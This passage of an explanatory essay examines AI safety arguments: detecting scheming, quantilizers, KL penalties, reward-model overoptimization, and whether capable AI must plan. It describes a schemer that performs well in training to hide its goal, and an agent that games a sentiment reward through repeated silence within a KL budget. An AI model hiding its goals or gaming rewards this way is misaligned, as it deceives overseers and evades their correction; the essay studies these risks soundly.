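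A more specific reply is that scheming is harder to detect than bad arithmetic. Testing a network on new sums shows whether it adds wrongly, but a schemer that understands its situation gives the right answers in training whatever it wants, so good performance doesn't reveal its goal. The sceptic in the discussion pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of every video game level learned to run right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. But that agent couldn't scheme, and the fix relied on its mistake being visible. The reply is sound for an AI that already has a hidden long-term goal and knows when its developers are testing it, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an AI.

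In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a defender of counting suggested that a random superintelligent network might have a 1 in $10^{9999}$ chance of being friendly, but that starting from a model trained on human text might raise the chance to about 20 percent, and further training to about 50 percent. The commenter said these were the first numbers to come to mind, and offered them to show that counting is informative even though the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training. On those figures, the disagreement with Belrose and Pope is mostly about the details. The post's author replied that most of the possible DNA that would build something as clever as a mouse would build it without legs, yet evolution readily produced legs.

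Bensinger doubts that learning from people makes a system's plans human in the way that matters. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he claims that AI systems' plans resemble random plans more than human ones, even when the systems are trained to imitate people. He argues that a system can model people without being anything like them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. If an imitator ever became capable of inventing brain emulation, he expects it would be a complex and alien optimization process that happens to be good at predicting people. He thinks humans are comparatively safe because of a lot of complicated machinery in the brain, which an AI doesn't acquire just by training on human data.

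Bensinger's point hardly matters for plans that people do write. If the imitator's outputs have the same distribution as ours, so do its plans, whatever goes on inside it. His point matters more when we ask for a plan that no human has come close to writing, because the training data then give very little information about what the distribution should be. He describes novel scientific work as almost entirely outside what the AI has trained on.

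### Changing the baseline

We can calculate the effect of a learned baseline when we know the probabilities. On a keyboard with 32 keys, each random keystroke carries 5 bits, so typing the 16 characters of "See you tomorrow" at random is improbable by 80 bits. But a person signing off to a colleague might write it one time in 32, which makes it improbable by only 5 bits.

For a target set $T$, let $r(T)$ be its probability under random action and $m(T)$ its probability under a model of human behaviour. Then

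$$-\log_2 m(T) = -\log_2 r(T) - \log_2\frac{m(T)}{r(T)}.$$

The last term, 75 bits in this example, measures how much less improbable the message is once we know how people behave. Random typing needs about $8 \times 10^{23}$ attempts for an even chance of producing the message, while sampling from a good model of how colleagues sign off needs 22.

Changing the baseline also changes the chance that a successful plan does harm, and this is the view's answer to Bensinger. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 1,024 successful plans are harmful. If all the plans are equally likely, a successful plan does harm 98 percent of the time. If each harmful plan is a million times less likely than each harmless one under a model of human behaviour, the figure drops to 0.004 percent, even though the number of harmful plans is the same.

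The factor of a million is invented, and for some kinds of harm the effect could be the opposite. People's plans often involve deceiving somebody, whereas random keystrokes almost never produce a convincing lie. We also can't look up $m(T)$ for a task that nobody has done. Nobody has written a working plan for whole-brain emulation, for example, so we don't know whether a model of human behaviour makes one improbable by 5 bits or by 500.

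### Choosing the best of several attempts

The simplest way to get better results from a baseline is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. Its distance from the baseline depends only on $n$, as long as no two outputs tie.

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the baseline that scores below the winner. The winner ranks below any given $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's rank is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single draw, and the KL divergence from the baseline is

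$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 2$ this is 0.19 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For $n = 1,024$ it is 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. Yudkowsky's score for the winner, with the same baseline, averages 10.8 bits. His score is higher partly because even a single random draw averages 1.4 bits on it but has a KL divergence of zero.

The density $nu^{n-1}$ is at most $n$, so best-of-$n$ can make no outcome more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the baseline, even if the score is badly wrong. If the baseline produces a harmful plan once in a million tries, the best of 1,024 plans is harmful at most about once in a thousand.

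Belrose and Pope use this method in their example of a hospital planner. A language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation, a second program estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that even an enormous $N$ wouldn't yield plans to hack the server or blackmail the administration, because such plans don't look like the safe ones in the training data. They expect plans that exploit the estimator's mistakes instead, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. This is a fair argument against treating the score as something the planner wants. But a plan to never operate is still a failure, and the example depends on the language model rarely proposing dangerous plans that the estimator rates as safe.

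### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the idea of limited selection into a proposal for safer AI. Her "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. The baseline might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-$n$ as a simpler method that is almost as good.

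The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the baseline probability of action $a$, let $q$ be the fraction that the quantilizer selects from, and let $c(a)$ be the harm that the action does, which is never negative. The quantilizer takes an action in the top fraction with probability $\gamma(a)/q$ and any other action with probability zero. (If an action straddles the boundary, its probability lies in between.) Its probability $Q(a)$ is therefore never more than $\gamma(a)/q$, and

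$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent is at most 10 times the baseline's, and from one that picks from the top 1 percent, at most 100 times. To bound this harm, we only need to know how much harm the baseline does on average, not which actions are harmful.

According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. If a strategy makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the baseline does, all the hidden harm could lie in that action. The post notes that an agent that gives itself a bonus for choosing common actions can still exceed this limit, because it tends to settle on one action and take it every time.

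The guarantee becomes weak when the task is hard. Suppose the baseline finds a working plan once in $2^{30}$ tries, or about once in a billion. To reliably choose a working plan, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about $2^{-30}$, and the guarantee then limits its harm only to about a billion times the baseline's. If the baseline causes a catastrophe once in $10^{12}$ tries, the quantilizer does so at most about once in a thousand. If the baseline does so once in $10^6$ tries, the bound on the probability is over 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

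| Baseline finds a working plan | Needed $q$ | Bound if baseline harm is $10^{-12}$ | Bound if baseline harm is $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in $2^5$ tries | 1/32 | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Once in $2^{30}$ tries | about $10^{-9}$ | about $10^{-3}$ | none |

In the bad case, the baseline produces harmful plans about a thousand times as often as working ones, so every working plan could be harmful. When $q$ equals the success rate, a quantilizer that ranks plans correctly draws from the baseline's successful plans, as Bensinger does in his thought experiment, but with weights taken from human behaviour. These plans may not all be harmful, but ruling out that worst case requires knowing what they have in common.

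MIRI acknowledges that repeated decisions cause a further problem. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of ten actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would otherwise be. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions with a polynomial-time algorithm. To achieve that running time, it assumes that costs are independent in a certain sense, so a harmful plan spread over many innocent-looking steps may fall outside the guarantee.

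The derivation also assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. *When to use quantilization* points out that if they can be arbitrarily good or bad, the quantilizer loses its guarantee, since it might avoid actions that did enormous unnoticed good. Only copying the baseline exactly is then safe, and that gives no improvement over it. The post also finds that copying is often better even under Taylor's assumption, because a quantilizer is worthwhile only if some fairly common actions are much better than average. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, an AI research organisation, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

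### Penalizing distance from the baseline

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually use a softer restraint. They reward the model for good outputs and subtract a penalty in proportion to its KL divergence from the model they started with. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $R(y)$ is the reward for output $y$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, the training objective is

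$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. We differentiate with respect to the probability of each output, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the total at 1, and get

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

The best policy therefore gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. Belrose and Pope interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence about what to do.

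Suppose a working plan earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the starting model finds a working plan once in $2^{30}$ tries. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, but the model still succeeds only once in 49,000 tries. With $\beta = 0.04$, it succeeds more than 98 percent of the time. In both cases, plans with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the starting model. This is the best argument for learned baselines, because if harmless successes were far more common than harmful ones before training, they still are afterwards.

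The argument fails if the reward favours the harmful plans. A limit on KL divergence is then a much weaker restraint than a quantilizer, because it limits an average, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each outcome can become. A quantilizer with $q = 1/22,026$ has a KL divergence of 10 nats from its baseline, and it can raise the probability of a harm from $10^{-12}$ to at most about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. A different policy with the same divergence could cause that harm 39 percent of the time, if all of its divergence came from making that one outcome more likely.

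### What happens when a model optimizes a learned reward

The reward in such training usually comes from a reward model, a program that has learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. This reward is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured what happens as a language model optimizes a reward model's score more and more strongly.

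To avoid the cost of human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

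The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and they depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and found that its predictions held with $n$ up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

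Larger proxies and more data both allowed more optimization before the gold score declined, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the proxy's errors had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising, though more slowly than the proxy's. The decline means that the errors had some other pattern, which the language model exploited.

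Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They also found that adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this might depend on their training settings.

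*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for the tendency to prefer longer answers didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

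Neither paper gives a rule for how far a given amount of preference data lets a model go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget in nats and $p$ the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the starting model is at most

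$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

They also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats at most four. But the data have to justify the budget. A gain of four standard deviations requires a $pM$ of at least about 1,500, and a gain of six requires about 33 million. Doubling the data justifies only about one more bit of optimization. Using 30 bits, as in the quantilizer example, would require a $pM$ of more than 500 million.

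To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Growth with the square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation and fitted much better than linear or square-root growth. The result held with noisy preferences and for both best-of-$n$ and the exponential reweighting described above.

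These studies partly support the learned-baseline view. A moderate amount of selection from a model trained on human text reliably improves its answers, which selecting among random actions with the same number of bits would never do. But the improvement eventually stops, and the safe amount of optimization grows very slowly with the data. In all of these studies, another AI model judges the answers, and the failures are bad answers to prompts, so we can't infer from them what a plan for a superhuman task looks like after 30 bits of selection.

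### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty keeps an AI close to a model of people, not to the people themselves. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but a model that imitates them gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the usual measure, the model is an excellent copy, only 0.001 nats from the person. An AI that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the AI sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

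*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a capable AI could exploit this gap. The paper considers an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit needed to write it as a program. Suppose something happens that never happened in the training data. "People carry on as usual" fits all the past data, and so does "people carry on as usual until this happens, and then do whatever maximizes the reward". If the second hypothesis takes 30 more bits to write, the imitator still gives it at least $2^{-30}$ of the weight of the first. An AI can therefore switch to maximizing reward and add only about 30 bits, or 21 nats, to the improbability of its behaviour under the imitator. Continuing to maximize reward adds almost nothing more, however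 long it lasts.

The required divergence from the baseline depends on how simple the new event and the reward are to describe, and more training data barely raises it. As data accumulate, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions absent from enormous datasets. Measuring the divergence by the total difference in probabilities instead would be worse. Under that constraint, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize the reward, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

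Their experiment uses the language model Mixtral as both the baseline and the environment. An AI agent plays a teacher, Mixtral plays the student, and the agent earns a reward for positive sentiment in each of the student's replies. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns half marks, and because empty turns are short, many more of them fit into one conversation. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time.

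GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, an agent could imitate any behaviour found in one conversation out of 22,000 while staying within 10 nats of the model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers responds to a student's worries with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model had learned from.

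The teacher's silence was far from catastrophic, and the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence was simple, but not because it maximized the reward, which is the link the proof relies on. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build, and Cohen and colleagues grant that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly the way they describe. The experiment does show that a modest KL limit can allow a lasting change in behaviour. It also gives developers a reason to limit the total KL divergence over a whole task, since a small average per token can hide a large divergence at the start.

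Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the baseline with a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking a human for help. As long as one of those hypotheses describes the human correctly, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the human. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The imitator would also ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, and on a task like brain emulation the human might not know the answer.

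## Whether reaching a small target requires planning

The main argument that capable AI systems will have to plan starts from unfamiliar situations, where an imitator has least to go on. Barnett and Gillen hold that an AI able to do hard tasks must work out its actions from the outcome it is meant to reach, because nobody could have stored the right actions in it beforehand. If they are right, an AI that cured cancer would have to be a planner, because a good memory or useful habits would not be enough.

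### From hard tasks to planning

Barnett and Gillen are discussing work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme or the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Much of this work must be done in order, since each discovery changes what to do next. Very few action sequences succeed, and nobody knows one in advance. A baker can follow a recipe step by step, but someone asking for a cure for cancer can only describe the result, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

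The obstacles are also unpredictable and varied. Engineers building a fusion rocket might find that the steel is bad and have to renegotiate with the supplier or switch to another. An AI that writes code might have to track down a strange hardware fault. Good responses to such obstacles have almost nothing in common except that they still lead to the desired outcome.

An AI could in principle store a response to every obstacle. But working out each response takes computation, and there may be arbitrarily many obstacles, so it takes less computation to work out a response only when an obstacle appears. To do that, the AI needs some way to recognize which responses lead to the outcome. Stored responses also fail completely against a new class of obstacle, whereas an AI that has the outcome as its goal can at least look for a way around it. Barnett and Gillen conclude that such an AI will be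 approximately "consequentialist", meaning that its behaviour is well described as taking actions to achieve an outcome.

The storage argument is stronger the more the obstacles interact. With 30 possible obstacles, each present or absent, there are about a billion combinations. An AI would need a billion stored plans if every combination called for a different one, but only 30 responses if it could deal with each obstacle separately. Barnett and Gillen don't show that the obstacles in research interact that much, though it is plausible, since a failed experiment often changes which of the remaining problems matter. Their appeal to entirely new obstacles is stronger, because separate responses stored for known obstacles wouldn't cover them.

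Neither point depends on how few sequences succeed. A walker who has memorized the way out of the ten-fork maze hits a target of 1 in 1,024 without planning. The rarity of success rules out luck, but evidence of planning has to come from the novelty of the obstacles.

### What counts as a goal

Barnett and Gillen define a consequentialist goal with mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $a_{0..t}$ be the AI's early actions, $s_{t..t+k}$ a short run of later states of the world, and $g$ whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if, for some small $\epsilon$,

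$$MI(a_{0..t};\, g \mid s_{t..t+k}) \le \epsilon.$$

In words, an observer who knows the outcome learns almost nothing more from the actions about whether the AI succeeded. If the goal is to get out of a building and the observer knows that the person is outside, the route adds no information about success. But if the goal is to leave by the left-hand door, the observer still needs to know the route, which supplies one full bit when there are two doors that people use equally often.

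Whether a goal counts as consequentialist depends on what the later states include. Suppose someone leaves wet footprints outside the left-hand door. An observer who sees them learns nothing more from the route, so leaving by that door now counts as a consequentialist goal too. Barnett and Gillen mention in a footnote that the definition works better if the states contain only facts relevant to the goal, but which door someone used is relevant to the goal of using that door. The definition also classifies goals, not ways of pursuing them. A walker who has memorized a list of turns and one who works out the route can both have the goal of getting out.

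A constraint is a requirement on the actions themselves, such as always acting kindly. If $c$ is whether the AI keeps to it, the corresponding condition is

$$MI(s_{t..t+k};\, c \mid a_{0..t}, s_{0..t}) \le \epsilon,$$

so once an observer knows what the AI did and what happened at the time, later events add almost nothing. Most real tasks combine the two. In chess, for example, the rules limit the moves and checkmate is the outcome.

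Barnett and Gillen therefore don't claim that a capable AI will pursue its goal by any means necessary, but they do think simple constraints are easy to get round. An AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A ban on manipulating someone is harder to evade, but it is naturally stated in terms of an outcome, such as whether the person's beliefs became less accurate.

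They also treat consequentialism as a matter of degree. A walking robot might recover from a gentle push but not from a fall, which is close to Flint's test of robustness. An AI can also be better or worse at weighing probabilities, such as when it has to turn down a series of bets that is certain to lose money. In January 2024 they thought that GPT-4 could appear consequentialist on tasks like those in its training data, but that it fairly often failed to when it met new obstacles. That judgement is now out of date, but it shows that they expected the difference to appear in unfamiliar situations.

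### Gillen's change of mind

Gillen used to believe nearly the opposite. He thought that language models were just simulators and therefore safe, that reinforcement learning was what could make them dangerous, and that developers could build superhuman helpers from language models with only a little extra training. He said so in a public presentation.

He now thinks his main mistake was to forget that the helpers had to be superhuman. The language models of the time were useful even though they didn't seem to contain an algorithm that chose actions for their consequences, and he assumed that a future model could do research without one too. But a model that does research has to deal with new obstacles, and he thinks it can only do so if it has some understanding of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes and uses that understanding to choose its actions.

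He made a related mistake about reinforcement learning. Suppose 90 percent of systems trained heavily with it are goal-directed, compared with 10 percent of those trained lightly. Light training then looks much safer. But if only goal-directed systems can do research, the lightly trained systems that can do research are all goal-directed too. Once we know what a system can do, knowing how much reinforcement learning it received doesn't help us predict whether it has goals.

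That reasoning is valid, but it assumes that research requires goal-directedness, which is the point in dispute. One participant in the discussion distinguished a system that pursues the same goal in every context from one that can pursue goals but whose goal, if any, depends on the context. They thought great capability implies only that a system can pursue goals. Gillen partly agreed, but he considers context-dependent goals unstable. For example, a person who ignored free money every Tuesday would be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to stop. He said he didn't know how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

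Another participant objected that a brilliant researcher needs the ability to pursue goals but not the habit of optimizing the whole universe for one of them. This seems right, since a system could work backwards from a theorem to a proof and then stop. The argument from new obstacles is a reason to expect planning while the system has a task, but it is much weaker evidence about what the system does otherwise.

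### A lock with a new code every time

Someone might reach a small target by luck, by repeating a remembered sequence, or by choosing actions that depend on the target. Suppose a two-button lock opens for one sequence of 20 presses, allows one attempt a day, and then picks a new code at random. Pressing at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of opening it, and remembering yesterday's code doesn't improve those odds. A single success could be luck, but the probability of two in a row by chance is about one in a trillion, so anyone who opens the lock day after day must be choosing presses that depend on the current code.

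A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, gives the minimum amount of dependence. If the person succeeds with probability $s$, their presses must carry at least about

$$20s - h(s)$$

bits of information about the code, where $h(s)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $s$. Someone who always succeeds needs all 20 bits. Someone who succeeds half the time needs at least 9.

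A process that keeps whatever works, as evolution does, can find a code without predicting anything, but only if the code stays the same for long enough. For example, if a lock displays the number of correct presses, changing one press at a time soon opens it. If the code changes after every entry, however, each display describes a code that no longer opens the lock, and the method does no better than chance. Selection is therefore a poor explanation of how a system overcomes obstacles that arise only once. It can still explain where the system came from, since evolution produced people who can read codes.

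Learned reflexes are harder to rule out. If the lock shows its current code on a screen, a person can copy it, like the walker who follows the lamps. The presses then carry all 20 bits, although nobody has compared the consequences of different presses. If the screen instead shows a puzzle whose answer is the code, with one puzzle for each code, a table of all the answers takes up only 2.6 megabytes. For a lock with 100 presses, the table would need more than $10^{30}$ entries, too many to store.

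But the solution could still be a short formula, such as subtracting two numbers on the screen. Barnett and Gillen distinguish strategies that an AI stores in advance from those it computes when it meets an obstacle. Applying a formula is the second kind, yet it needn't involve comparing outcomes. A better test is to swap the functions of the two buttons and tell the person. Someone who understands how the lock works can adjust at once, but someone with only a reflex will keep failing until they learn a new one.

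### How much an observation can add

Control theory has a general version of the claim that repeated success requires information. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that observe a system before acting with controllers that don't. They measured success as a reduction in entropy, so a controller does well if it makes the system's final state more predictable than its initial state.

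Let $X$ be the initial state, $C$ the controller's action and $X'$ the final state, and write $H$ for entropy in bits. The reduction $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$ satisfies

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C).$$

Here $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the initial state and the action, and $\Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction that a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution.

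Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a proof that explains why the starting distribution has to vary. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action $c$. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes $c$ would do, except that the initial states follow the distribution $p(x \mid c)$. So it can't beat the blind maximum there:

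$$H(X \mid c) - H(X' \mid c) \le \Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}}.$$

Averaging over actions gives $H(X' \mid C) \ge H(X \mid C) - \Delta H^{\max}_{\text{blind}}$. Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average, so $H(X') \ge H(X' \mid C)$. The result follows because $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$ is the mutual information between $X$ and $C$.

In their simplest example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the switch's final position any more predictable. A controller that sees the switch can always make sure it ends up off, and so uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 11 percent of the time, the controller gets only half a bit of information and removes half a bit of entropy.

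*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game that is closer to the changing lock. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and a player then enters a string. If the strings match, the final state is 00000. Otherwise, the final state is the computer's string. The player may see some of the computer's digits first, and guesses 1 for any digits they haven't seen.

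A blind player can remove at most one bit of entropy. The player removes the full bit if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, because entering 11111 then always leads to 00000. By the theorem, a player who removes more than one bit must therefore have information about the computer's string.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed | Information that the theorem implies |
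|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The bound holds in every row but is often weak. A player who has seen three digits does far better than chance, yet the theorem doesn't imply that this player has seen any. Touchette and Lloyd say a bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. This limit applies to the total reduction compared with the best blind result, not to each further digit, so the fifth digit removes 2.83 bits without violating it.

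A player can also have full information about the code and still fail. Someone who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has five bits of mutual information but never gets a match. A predictable outcome can also be a failure. Someone who jams the changing lock shut makes its final state perfectly predictable without ever seeing the code.

Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't fix the theorem, because the blind baseline still allows any starting distribution, including one in which the code is already certain and observation can't help. A useful version would have to compare the controller with a blind one facing the same random codes. For the changing lock, the Fano calculation makes this comparison directly.

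The theorem also covers only one step, while plans have many. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak. It guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit. Other strategies may exceed it, because a controller with a memory can use earlier observations to choose its current action, and the formula leaves out that connection.

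Still, the work on control supports part of Barnett and Gillen's argument. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If uncertainty doubles at every step, somebody who knows the position to one part in 1,024 has lost track of it after ten steps. Touchette and Lloyd show that when every available action spreads states apart like this, no blind controller can hold the system in place. In this example, the controller needs at least one new bit per step, so no list of actions written in advance will work. But the controller they discuss acts by reflex, much like a thermostat. It just adjusts a setting in proportion to the system's distance from the target.

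*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also distinguishes having information from having a model. It argues that an older theorem by Conant and Ashby shows only that an optimal controller with no unnecessary randomness behaves as if it first reconstructed the system's state and then chose its output. The controller needn't do this internally, so the theorem doesn't prove what it is often taken to mean, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The post then gives a condition under which the controller must actually build a model, based on a bottleneck that limits how much information it can pass on.

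### When one bit unlocks many

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a single bit of observation can make possible. His measure of optimization, which differs from Touchette and Lloyd's, is how much an observer could learn about an agent's randomly assigned goal from the outcome. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes scores 3 bits.

On this measure, observing one bit can add hundreds of bits of optimization. Suppose a machine takes a 1,001-digit binary number and has a hidden setting, "odd" or "even". If the number matches the setting, the machine prints it; otherwise it prints zero. An agent that doesn't know the setting gets its number printed half the time, which gives it about 500 bits on average. An agent that knows the setting can use one digit to match it and choose the other 1,000 freely, so it always gets 1,000 bits, about 500 more than without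 that knowledge.

A password gives an even larger effect. If a random 50-bit password protects a channel that carries a million bits, an agent that has to guess the password controls about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that knows the password controls the full million. An agent that knows 49 of the 50 bits guesses correctly half the time, so learning the last bit increases the average number of bits it controls by about half a million.

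The password example doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, whose blind baseline could include a case where the password is known. But it does show that an agent can have a large effect without much observation or thought. Somebody built the machine and the channel, and the agent needs only the password. One reader objected that the agent must also know what the machine does. A stolen password to a rich player's account in an online game is of little use to someone who knows nothing about the game. That is fair, but the agent might have learned to use the account by habit, so it would need knowledge but not planning.

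### Good moves without looking ahead

Experiments on games give some idea of how often habits are enough. Laidlaw and colleagues' "effective horizon", from 2023, measures how much search an environment demands. Their method tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, completes each one with $m$ runs of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average reward. With $A$ actions available at each step, this takes $A^k m$ runs per decision, which can be written as $A^H$ with

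$$H = k + \log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that reliably leads to optimal play.

For a fixed 20-press lock that gives no feedback before it opens, $H$ is about 20. Looking further ahead reduces the number of random runs needed for each sequence but increases the number of sequences by the same factor. If the reward is instead the number of correct presses, looking one press ahead is enough. About 50 random runs for each button show which one is right, so $H$ is $1 + \log_2 50$, or less than 7. Both locks have one correct sequence in about a million, but each decision takes around 100 runs with feedback and about a million without it.

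Looking one action ahead was also enough in most of the environments Laidlaw and colleagues tested. A network can learn the averages from random play in training and then act on them without looking ahead. Success in such games is therefore poor evidence of planning, even if it would be unlikely by chance.

A network can play chess very well without explicit search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games and used Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches through possible continuations, to evaluate the legal moves in each position. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations, using about 15 billion examples. The network played the move with the highest predicted evaluation and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

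This result from 2024 counts against the idea that an agent must search at the moment it acts. But the network learned from the results of an enormous amount of earlier search by Stockfish. Barnett and Gillen could answer that no such teacher exists for a problem nobody has solved. Chess also has the same rules in every game, so the network never faces a new kind of obstacle.

A network without an explicit search program may still look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined the network of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity during a single evaluation, with 92 percent accuracy in positions where the network rated one line of play clearly best. Interfering with the activity on the squares of such future moves also affected the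 network's choice of current move. Some behavior that looks like a reflex may therefore be the result of a short plan.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the puzzle unsolvable. Random play almost never succeeds because few sequences of moves solve the puzzle and many mistakes are irreversible.

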